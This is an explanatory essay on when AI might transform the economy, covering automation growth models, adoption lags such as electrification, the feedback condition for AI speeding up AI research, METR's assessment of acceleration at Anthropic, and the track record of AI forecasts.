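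Growth can stay steady forever if machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year, but it accelerates if they take over a fixed fraction of all the original tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5 with workers free to move, automating 1% of the original tasks each year would produce growth of about 2% at first, 4% after 50 years and 20% after 90. At 5% a year, growth would start at about 10% and reach 30% after roughly 13 years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

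### Dates and growth rates

Jones and Tonetti take the pace of automation from the past and calculate its effect on growth. Weak-links models like theirs don't independently estimate when AI will be able to do a task, so someone who expects AI to master most work by 2035 can reject their dates while accepting their elasticity. Their results support a late economic effect only if automation is gradual or some essential tasks remain unautomated for decades.

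The models' predictions about eventual growth are also much more fragile than their prediction of a slow start. Jones and Tonetti reduce the strength of the feedback to a single number. Below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, and above 1 it explodes. Their slow case comes out at 0.95. By their approximate formula, an elasticity of 0.5 would raise the number to about 1.3 if the rest of the calibration stayed the same, so the slow case would also end in an explosion. But their rough rule for the timing of such an explosion,

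years = 1 / ((feedback − 1) × initial growth)

then gives about 170 years. A modest change in the elasticity reverses the final outcome without bringing it into this century, whereas switching to the computer industry's rate of automation brings the explosion forward to around 2060.

Coey (2025) argues that the cost disease could hold back aggregate growth even as AI transforms large sectors and greatly raises living standards. For example, legal advice and software could become almost free while housing and nursing take up most household spending.

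Remote work could likewise be fully automated without meeting either of the usual growth thresholds for transformative AI. If the 19% gain from unlimited cognitive labour arrived over ten years, it would add less than 2 percentage points to annual growth. The 48% gain would add about 4, enough to lift growth from 2% to about 6% for a decade, which is still far below 30%. These figures assume that the extra cognitive labour does not help automate physical tasks. If it produced capable robots within the decade, the cap would rise before the economy reached it.

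## From invention to widespread use

Real firms usually take longer to automate a task than Jones and Tonetti assume, and they cannot start until someone has turned a research idea into a product they can rely on. Several arguments for a long timeline rest on these delays:

1. Earlier technologies of comparable importance took decades to go from invention to a large economic effect.
2. Much of that time went into changes that better technology does not speed up, such as redesigning workplaces, retraining people and rewriting laws.
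3. AI will need changes of the same kind.

If all three are true, the economy might not change much until the 2040s or later, even if AGI arrived by 2030.

### The path from idea to reorganised work

Different arguments for long timelines concern different parts of this path. The measures in the table mostly follow Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which pair each stage with its own kind of evidence.

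| Stage | What has to happen | Usual measure | Arguments for delay at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone thinks of a method that could work | None | AI still lacks continual learning, or a human-like way to generalise |
| Working method | Researchers get it to perform well | Benchmarks | Compute and text run short; skill in mathematics transfers poorly |
| Reliable product | A company builds something customers can depend on | Trials of how much it helps users | Agents make too many mistakes or cost too much |
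| Adoption | People and firms start to use it | Surveys | Habit, regulation and liability |
| Reorganisation of work | Firms, training and laws change to exploit it | Output and employment statistics | Electrification took about 40 years |

A capability arrives late if a working method takes a long time to develop, and its effects arrive later still if people are slow to adopt it and reorganise their work around it. Between these stages, the method has to become reliable, and much of the disagreement about slow adoption is about whether AI is reliable enough yet. The stages also overlap, since companies improve a product by watching people use it.

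### Three lags in AI

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust the weights. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that convinced most of the field that neural networks worked, came 26 years later, in 2012. Researchers had neglected neural networks for much of that time, and the chips were too slow. But banks were already using networks trained by backpropagation to read cheques in the 1990s, so the method took only about ten years to reach a first useful product.

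Self-driving cars took longer to get from a working method to a product. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a race across the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle covered about 7 miles of the roughly 150-mile course. Five vehicles finished the following year's race, and six completed a course with traffic in 2007. Thirteen years later, in October 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix.

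The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had a much shorter lag. Google researchers published it in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five and a half years later.

These cases cannot show that the lag between invention and widespread use is shrinking. An idea from 2017 that was widely used by 2026 had a lag of at most nine years, so a list of recent successes contains only short lags. The starting points are not comparable either. The transformer improved on neural networks that already worked, and measured from backpropagation, ChatGPT took 36 years. People also choose examples that support their views, with sceptics citing cars and optimists citing chatbots. A fair test would list the promising ideas of a single year and follow all of them, including those that never came into widespread use.

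How quickly a technology spreads probably depends more on how much harm its mistakes can do than on when it was invented. OpenAI could release a chatbot that often made things up, but Waymo needed a car that rarely crashed before it could release one. If researchers found a good method of continual learning, office software might use it within a few years, but hospitals might take much longer.

### The electric motor

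The electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David compared with the computer, is the standard example of slow reorganisation. US factories probably first used motors to drive machinery in 1883 (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Motors still made up less than 5% of factories' capacity for driving machines in 1899 (David, 1990), but their share rose to just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929 (David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*).

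Before electrification, a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the factory ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, which turned all day even when few machines were in use. At first, owners simply replaced the engine with a motor. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Later, each motor drove a small group of machines, and eventually each machine had its own motor.

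Most of the benefit came when each machine got its own electric motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Managers could also alter one department without stopping the others. Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year.

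Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching from steam to electricity. Devine cites an engineer's 1891 comparison, in which electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small users and more expensive for large ones. David and Wright add that the price of power fell substantially only between about 1914 and 1917, and that scrapping a steam-driven factory that still worked did not pay.

But electricity was only one cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which encouraged firms to use labour better. In Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), the economist Richard Langlois attributes the growth more to America's tolerance for creative destruction, in which new firms and methods displace old ones, than to any particular technology. He points out that the growth was spread across many sectors.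 However, David and Wright found that output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that electrified more, which is hard to explain by institutions that all industries shared.

The precedent of electricity supports a long lag, but we can't use it to predict a date. Electricity's productivity surge began 36 years after the first factory motor. The same interval would put AI's surge in 2048 counting from AlexNet, or in 2058 counting from ChatGPT. Much of the delay also came from expensive power and long-lasting factory buildings, which matter less for office work.

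### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can lower measured productivity before raising it. Suppose that 100 workers make 100 units a year, and their firm assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures for a year. The firm makes only 90 units that year, so output per worker falls by 10%, even though the firm now has better procedures, which its accounts do not record as an asset. The next year, all 100 workers use the new procedures and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by 33%, although the improvement on the original process is 20%.

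A graph of measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this idea to US data on computers in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). After they adjusted for unrecorded investment related to hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. In their 2018 working paper, they put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004. The adjustment therefore added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over those 13 years, far too little to hide a transformation of the economy. They found that the effects of AI were still small but growing.

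The delay has not obviously shortened with newer technologies. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared the arrival of electricity and information technology and found that productivity slowed more in the computer era. For individual firms, though, the dip may be brief. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that early industrial uses of AI disrupted production at first, but that most firms improved in the medium term.

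The J-curve can explain why a useful technology has no visible effect yet, but a technology that is useless would also have no visible effect. A forecast based on the J-curve therefore needs separate evidence that firms are making the investments it describes.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people will control AI as a tool and that its effects will spread over decades. The word does not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

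"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between methods, such as language models, applications, which are the products companies build with those methods, and adoption. A better method does not automatically give a hospital a better product, and even with one, the hospital may not change how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who infer economic effects from benchmarks skip most of these steps.

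In fields where mistakes are dangerous, safety limits the speed of every step. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis.

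Like Reed, they argue that slow adoption can delay capability. A self-driving car gets better by driving on real roads, but its developer can expand the tests only as fast as safety allows. AI may need the same slow cycle to learn other occupations. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* relays the objection that general skills acquired in one field might make much of this feedback unnecessary in the next. This objection returns to the disagreement about how well skills transfer between fields, which the history of electricity cannot settle.

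Narayanan restated the view in a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said it holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. But he also argued that self-improvement in a laboratory would not put everyone out of work. Medical treatments, for example, would still need years of clinical trials.

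He went further, saying that existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. He said firms had barely begun to reorganise, even in software, where writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI took over that third entirely, output per engineer would rise by only half until firms sped up the rest.

### How many use AI, and how much

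Survey estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on what they count. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey found that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 9% in mid-2025. The bureau then asked about use in *any* business function, and the share was about 18% at the end of 2025, though much of that increase came from the new question. The survey also counts a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot the same as a bank that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

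Consumers have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers. About 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, whereas only 20% used personal computers three years after those reached the mass market. By October 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI. But an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that a computer cost far more than a free chatbot, and that the 40% who used AI did so for a total of only 0.5 to 3.5% of all US work hours.

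The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who ran that survey, estimate that AI use at work grew from 4.1% of work hours in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, people would be using AI for half of all work hours by around 2030. Growth usually slows well before that point, and using AI for an hour doesn't mean automating an hour of work. Even so, these figures make it doubtful that adoption itself will take decades, so the case for a long delay depends mainly on how long reorganisation takes.

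### The skilled immigrant

The strongest objection is that a true substitute for a worker would not need to wait for any of this. In the essay that Grilo reposted, Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately. They find work, learn local customs and start businesses without anyone first redesigning the economy around them, and AGI could by definition do the same. Byrnes and Patel conclude that if AI is spreading slowly, it still lacks abilities that those immigrants have.

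Patel gives two reasons why such an AI would be easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but a company that had tested one AI worker could run more copies of it.

Real immigrants do not always find work that uses their skills so quickly. Immigration from the former Soviet Union raised Israel's population by about 12% between 1990 and 1994, and many of the engineers and doctors among the arrivals had to take unskilled jobs at first. A foreign surgeon usually cannot operate in the United States without further training and a licence. But delays like these last years, and most occupations do not require a licence, so such delays would not postpone the automation of remote work by decades.

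Narayanan and Kapoor's list of barriers suggests three replies, which differ in strength:

- Liability is a real difference between AI and people. An employee can lose a licence or go to prison, whereas a company that uses AI bears more of the blame itself, and a fault in one copy may affect every copy. Regulators could keep AI out of some jobs even if it did them well.
- Unwritten procedures are a weaker reply. Immigrants learn them by watching and asking, so an AI that could not do so would lack just the sort of ability Patel means.
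- Complementary investment explains why the full benefit might come late, but an employer could put a true substitute into an existing job without reorganising anything.

Narayanan answers this last point with the example of the electric motor, which disappointed factory owners who installed it in place of a steam engine. But early motors cost large factories more than steam engines did. Motors were cheaper for small users, who had a reason to switch without waiting for a new kind of building. This history suggests that a direct replacement can spread quickly once it costs less and works as well as what it replaces.

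Some of Narayanan's own evidence supports Patel. His team found that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years, but their reliability, which includes consistency and recognising their own mistakes, rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. He treats reliability as distinct from capability, but an employer would consider an erratic worker less capable. This evidence suggests that adoption seems slow partly because the models are not yet reliable enough. Better models could remove that part of the delay without any change in laws or workplaces.

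### Fast gains after a slow start

Gains can come quickly once a firm has a product worth using. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that technologies usually reach a point where adopting them makes economic sense, and that productivity in that part of the economy then rises rapidly before levelling off. It cites Fiszbein and colleagues' research on electrification and Bartel's on computerised machines. National growth can still look gradual, because industries reach that point in different decades.

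Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be staggered in this way. The effects would be less staggered if a single system, such as a true substitute for remote workers, became good enough for many occupations at about the same time. Established firms might still be slow to reorganise, but in office work a new competitor could build its procedures around AI from the start. It would need customers and sometimes a licence, but it would not have to build a factory.

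## Whether AI will speed up AI research

AI developers already delegate much of their work to AI, and that work produces better AI. If this speeds up their research, they will overcome many of the obstacles to transformative AI sooner. Getting AI to learn on the job, making agents cheap and building robots that can cope with unfamiliar homes are all partly research problems, so an advance that would take human researchers until 2045 might come in the 2030s.

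People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for everything from AI that makes researchers more productive to AI that turns itself into a superintelligence. Naam expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help. He doubts that this would lead to runaway progress, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether he is right depends on how fast the difficulty rises compared with AI's ability to do research.

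### The feedback condition

A single number, r, can express this comparison. It is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles:

S = R^r

Here S is software quality, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and R is all the research effort so far. Both start at 1.

Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. When software quality doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling requires more research than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

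2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, this ratio is less than 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the acceleration fades.

AI researchers also need chips for experiments, and better software does not add any. Suppose researchers and experimental compute matter equally, so that doubling the researchers alone multiplies research effort by 1.41, the square root of two. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2. The table shows how long each doubling of software quality takes if the first takes six months.

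| Case | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5, researchers only | 6 months | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 3 months |
| r = 0.5, researchers only | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| r = 1.5, fixed experimental compute matters equally | 6 months | 6.7 months | 7.6 months | 8.5 months |

A feedback loop that weakens over time can still produce a lot of progress. In the last case, software quality rises 16-fold in under two and a half years.

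Forethought examines fixed experimental compute as an obstacle to an intelligence explosion, along with the months it can take to train each new model. It concludes that both would slow progress but that developers might get around them, since better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If experiments became cheaper as fast as software improved, the last case would behave like the first. Training time doesn't seem to be a severe limit yet. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

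### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

The formula assumes that AI can do all of the research. Erdil doubts that AI will be able to do this long before it can do other office work, because he thinks an AI researcher's job is about as messy as most office jobs. He also thinks that even automated researchers would be short of compute and real-world data.

Dwarkesh Patel, quoted at length in Noahpinion, now argues that AI research is unusually easy to automate. Models could not add reliably in 2023 and have since solved a Millennium problem, which Patel attributes to their persistence and ability to connect ideas from distant fields. He thinks AI research rewards the same strengths and lets models practice in the same way, because developers can check a model's answers and give it thousands of attempts. He estimates that current models work at about ten times human speed, so an automated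 researcher that also worked nights and weekends would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person.

Patel is right about a large part of the work, because a program can measure whether a change lowers a model's loss or makes its code run faster. But a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large training run, which costs far more. Research also involves choosing questions, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this badly, though they handled the engineering well.

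Patel's argument is weaker for the abilities that sceptics say are missing. If developers want a model that learns a job as well as a new employee does, they need a test of that ability before an automated researcher can improve it.

### Naam's estimate

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength on the same scale as r, then r is now about 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, each doubling of software quality would take 16 times as long as the one before, so AI research would soon add almost nothing without more chips.

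Some of the evidence in Naam's October essay comes from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. On average, each doubling of tokens increased experiments by about 7%. He also notes that in Anthropic's data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of AI research tasks but completed none autonomously.

The token figures probably make AI look less useful than it is. Researchers barely used agents at first, so even modest help required an enormous percentage increase in tokens. Counting experiments also leaves out whether they became larger or better chosen. If OpenAI's researchers had to wait for chips, the count partly reflects that shortage. A shortage would still slow the loop, but it would not show that AI is bad at research. Naam calls his calibration tentative and asks for better data.

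### Millions of agents at once

If companies could run millions of AI researchers, their numbers might make up for their individual weaknesses. Models that predict an explosion usually assume something like this. Naam cites a Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, before accounting for the growing difficulty of further progress.

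Naam argues that the evidence on teams of agents points to much lower returns. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If it grows as the number of agents to the power of 0.1, doubling it takes 1,024 times as many. In the clearest results for larger teams, the gains look even smaller. They are at best logarithmic, so going from a thousand agents to a million helps no more than going from one to a thousand. He concludes that even a billion copies of today's models might not produce repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

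OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result looks like a counterexample, since about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Naam replies that the team's size doesn't show how much the additional agents contributed, which is fair because nobody has reported how well 100 agents would have done.

But Naam's evidence concerns how well agents work together on one hard problem. He accepts that doubling the number of agents can double output when their jobs are independent. Much of AI research may consist of such jobs. One agent can write faster code for a chip while another filters training data and a third builds a practice environment. Parallel agents could help a lot if progress comes mainly from thousands of such improvements, but they may not if it depends on a few new ideas, such as a human-like way to learn.

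### The rising cost of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a broader case for diminishing returns. According to Noahpinion, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but show that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

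That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out. Even when r is 1.5, ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of software quality takes 59% more research than the previous one. The loop still accelerates because each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers. The acceleration would fade only if the research needed more than doubled each time. Past spending also went mostly to human researchers and chips, and AI could make the labour much cheaper.

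### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and relied on Anthropic's records of their scores.

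The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it combines results from about 300 models on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Researchers can score a model even if they tested it on only some of the benchmarks. To detect acceleration, they fit two straight lines to the scores over time and compare the slopes.

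METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have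 been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration could be the company catching up.

Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the change. As thezvi acknowledges, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once in early 2026 and otherwise continued at its old rate. Epoch AI's public index was also still close to its earlier trend in September.

### Causes and possible limits

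METR is confident that Anthropic did not accelerate by increasing its training compute faster than before, so better methods and data must account for all of the extra progress. If Anthropic's training compute had been growing fivefold a year and its methods had been improving threefold, the industry's approximate rates, then a 1.9-fold acceleration would require methods to improve about 34-fold a year. The 1.4-fold acceleration estimated for all developers would require about a ninefold improvement. Anthropic's methods may have improved that much, or the index may have risen faster than general ability, since developers can raise scores by training on tasks like those in the benchmarks.

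METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace with AI and would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without it, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Brinsa, one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

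METR also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This counts against the limits Erdil emphasises, but only for that period. METR is not confident in the finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal by saying the details could show rivals how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's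 own analysis in the coming weeks.

Readers have to trust METR's judgement, but there are reasons to do so. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR (2026) was also willing to criticise Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

### The companies' own measures

Other measures give very different figures, mostly because they count different things. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

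METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to infer from the code how much more research each person was doing. He calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one. At OpenAI, Tadepalli calculated a gain of only 1.3 times from researchers' own answers.

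Even an accurate measure of personal productivity would overstate the effect on progress. In a METR survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Experiments also take time and compute. If researchers and experimental compute matter equally, a 12-fold gain in researchers' productivity alone raises research effort only about 3.5-fold.

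Anthropic has been cautious in its public statements. In August it said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic considered it plausible that it had passed a factor of 2, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators.

METR and the companies all describe research that still involves people. METR was told that AI helps mainly as an assistant, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, but its agents still often need help with tasks that take a few hours.

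### Whether a doubled pace refutes the sceptics

If METR is right, AI already has a large effect on the pace of research at one leading company. That would contradict one of Naam's reasons for doubt listed by Noahpinion, that there is no sign of acceleration. But progress can double in speed even if r is below 1.

AI may have sped up research in a single jump. Suppose Anthropic's research effort had been doubling every year, and that in October 2025 AI made it seven times as large but added no further gain afterwards. Software would then improve three times as fast as before over the first year, which is roughly what it would take to double the index's pace if compute growth stayed the same. The speedup would shrink as accumulated research caught up with the higher effort. In the second year, software would improve only about 1.5 times as fast as before, and the index would rise about 1.2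 times as fast. In the long run, the jump would bring later milestones forward by little more than a year.

METR's evidence fits this less well than it did a few months earlier, because according to Brinsa the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. But a lasting change doesn't require r to be above 1 either, as long as companies keep adding chips. If AI does all the research, software growth eventually settles at

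r / (1 − r) × growth in chips

with both growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the chips that run AI researchers multiply 2.6-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock grew in the year to 2026. An r of just under 0.8 would then keep software improving nearly 30-fold a year, about three times the old rate on that scale. Nothing would explode, and progress would slow when the supply of chips did.

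The difference between these cases matters more for a long timeline than whether an explosion eventually happens. If the old pace would reach a milestone in 2045, a single jump would move it to about 2044, while a pace that stayed twice as fast would move it to about 2036. If r were above 1, the milestone would come even earlier.

The index can help distinguish these cases. Growth over the year to October 2027 at about 1.2 times the historical rate would suggest a single jump, and growth well above twice the historical rate would suggest a loop that is getting stronger. Growth near twice the historical rate would leave open whether r is above 1. None of these results would show how much faster AI is improving at work that no program can grade, which milestones such as the full automation of remote work also depend on.

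## The record of forecasts

In November 2026, METR's finding at Anthropic led several well-known forecasters to bring their dates forward sharply. One reason to distrust such shifts is that experts have repeatedly and confidently predicted human-level AI, or the automation of some job, far too early. Perhaps today's short forecasts therefore deserve less weight. How much less depends on how closely the old forecasts resemble the new ones, and on whether forecasters have also predicted advances too late.

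### Forecasts that were too early

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

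Predictions about particular jobs have failed too. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes were offering a record number of radiology training places. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

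Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. It took eight years, and even then the cars were available only in Phoenix. In 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla did not carry its first paying robotaxi passengers until June 2025, in a few cars with a safety monitor on board.

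Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates were much like non-experts'. Armstrong and Sotala found this unsurprising, because people develop good judgement through quick feedback, which a 20-year forecast doesn't provide.

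### Whether the old failures fit today's forecasts

Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed was wrong, but that would be true today whether human-level AI arrives in 2028 or 2128, because no forecast of its arrival can be proved right until it arrives. Someone who predicted in 2012 that it would take 15 to 25 years was predicting 2027–2037, and may still be right.

A forecast date for AGI that keeps moving later does not necessarily show bias. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, which makes her median wait about 20 years. If AGI hasn't arrived after a year, her median wait is still 20 years, so her forecast date moves one year later every year even though she has made no mistake.

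The past errors also imply a smaller correction to current forecasts than people usually suppose. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was too short by a factor of about four, and Brin's by a factor of 1.6. Applied to a two-year forecast made in late 2026, those factors give dates between 2030 and 2034. Stretching two years to several decades requires assuming that the delay does not depend on the length of the forecast, for instance because AI lacks some ability that will take decades to develop. That could be true, but the case for long timelines would then rest mainly on evidence that AI lacks that ability, and the failed forecasts would add little to it.

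Simon and Minsky are also poor comparisons for today's forecasters, because they had no trend to measure and were extrapolating from programs that proved simple theorems or played a fair game of draughts. Hinton is a closer comparison. He had seen networks do one part of a job very well and inferred that they would soon do the whole job. People make the same kind of inference when they extrapolate from AI's performance in programming and mathematics to all office work, and forecasts based on it should be discounted more heavily.

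### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of benchmark results have usually been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score in mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, found the same in a tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on shorter-range questions, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

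In Todd's review of recent forecasts, people underestimated how fast AI's capabilities and revenue would grow, but correctly predicted that output and employment would barely change by late 2026. So the panel isn't necessarily underestimating AI's economic effects. But the correct prediction is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people with short timelines expected the same thing.

Forecasts about real work have also expected change too soon. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him about it in February 2026, Amodei said that it had happened at Anthropic and that people had read too much into the prediction. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, agrees with much of what Amodei said but calls the prediction "clearly wrong". Experts can therefore underestimate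 benchmark scores and still expect AI to change real work too soon. It is sensible to expect higher scores than they do, but to adjust their dates for economic change less, if at all.

### People who changed their dates

In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023, Ege Erdil, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Erdil's median was 40 years away, Cotra's 13 and Kokotajlo's four. By April 2025, Erdil had shortened his median to 20 years.

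When Erdil debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, he had joined Google DeepMind and his median for full automation was 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If "full automation" includes physical work, which is unclear from the summary of the debate, his median has moved by more than five years since 2025. His reason for expecting full automation much later than Kokotajlo has not changed. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give a software-only intelligence explosion more than a 10 to 20% chance within three years, whereas Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil still expects substantial progress in 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

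Patel shortened his forecast faster. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reports that in October he expected systems that match people in every cognitive domain in a couple of years. He also mentioned an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months but would not tell him why. On 13 November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. His main reasons were METR's finding and the speed of progress in mathematics.

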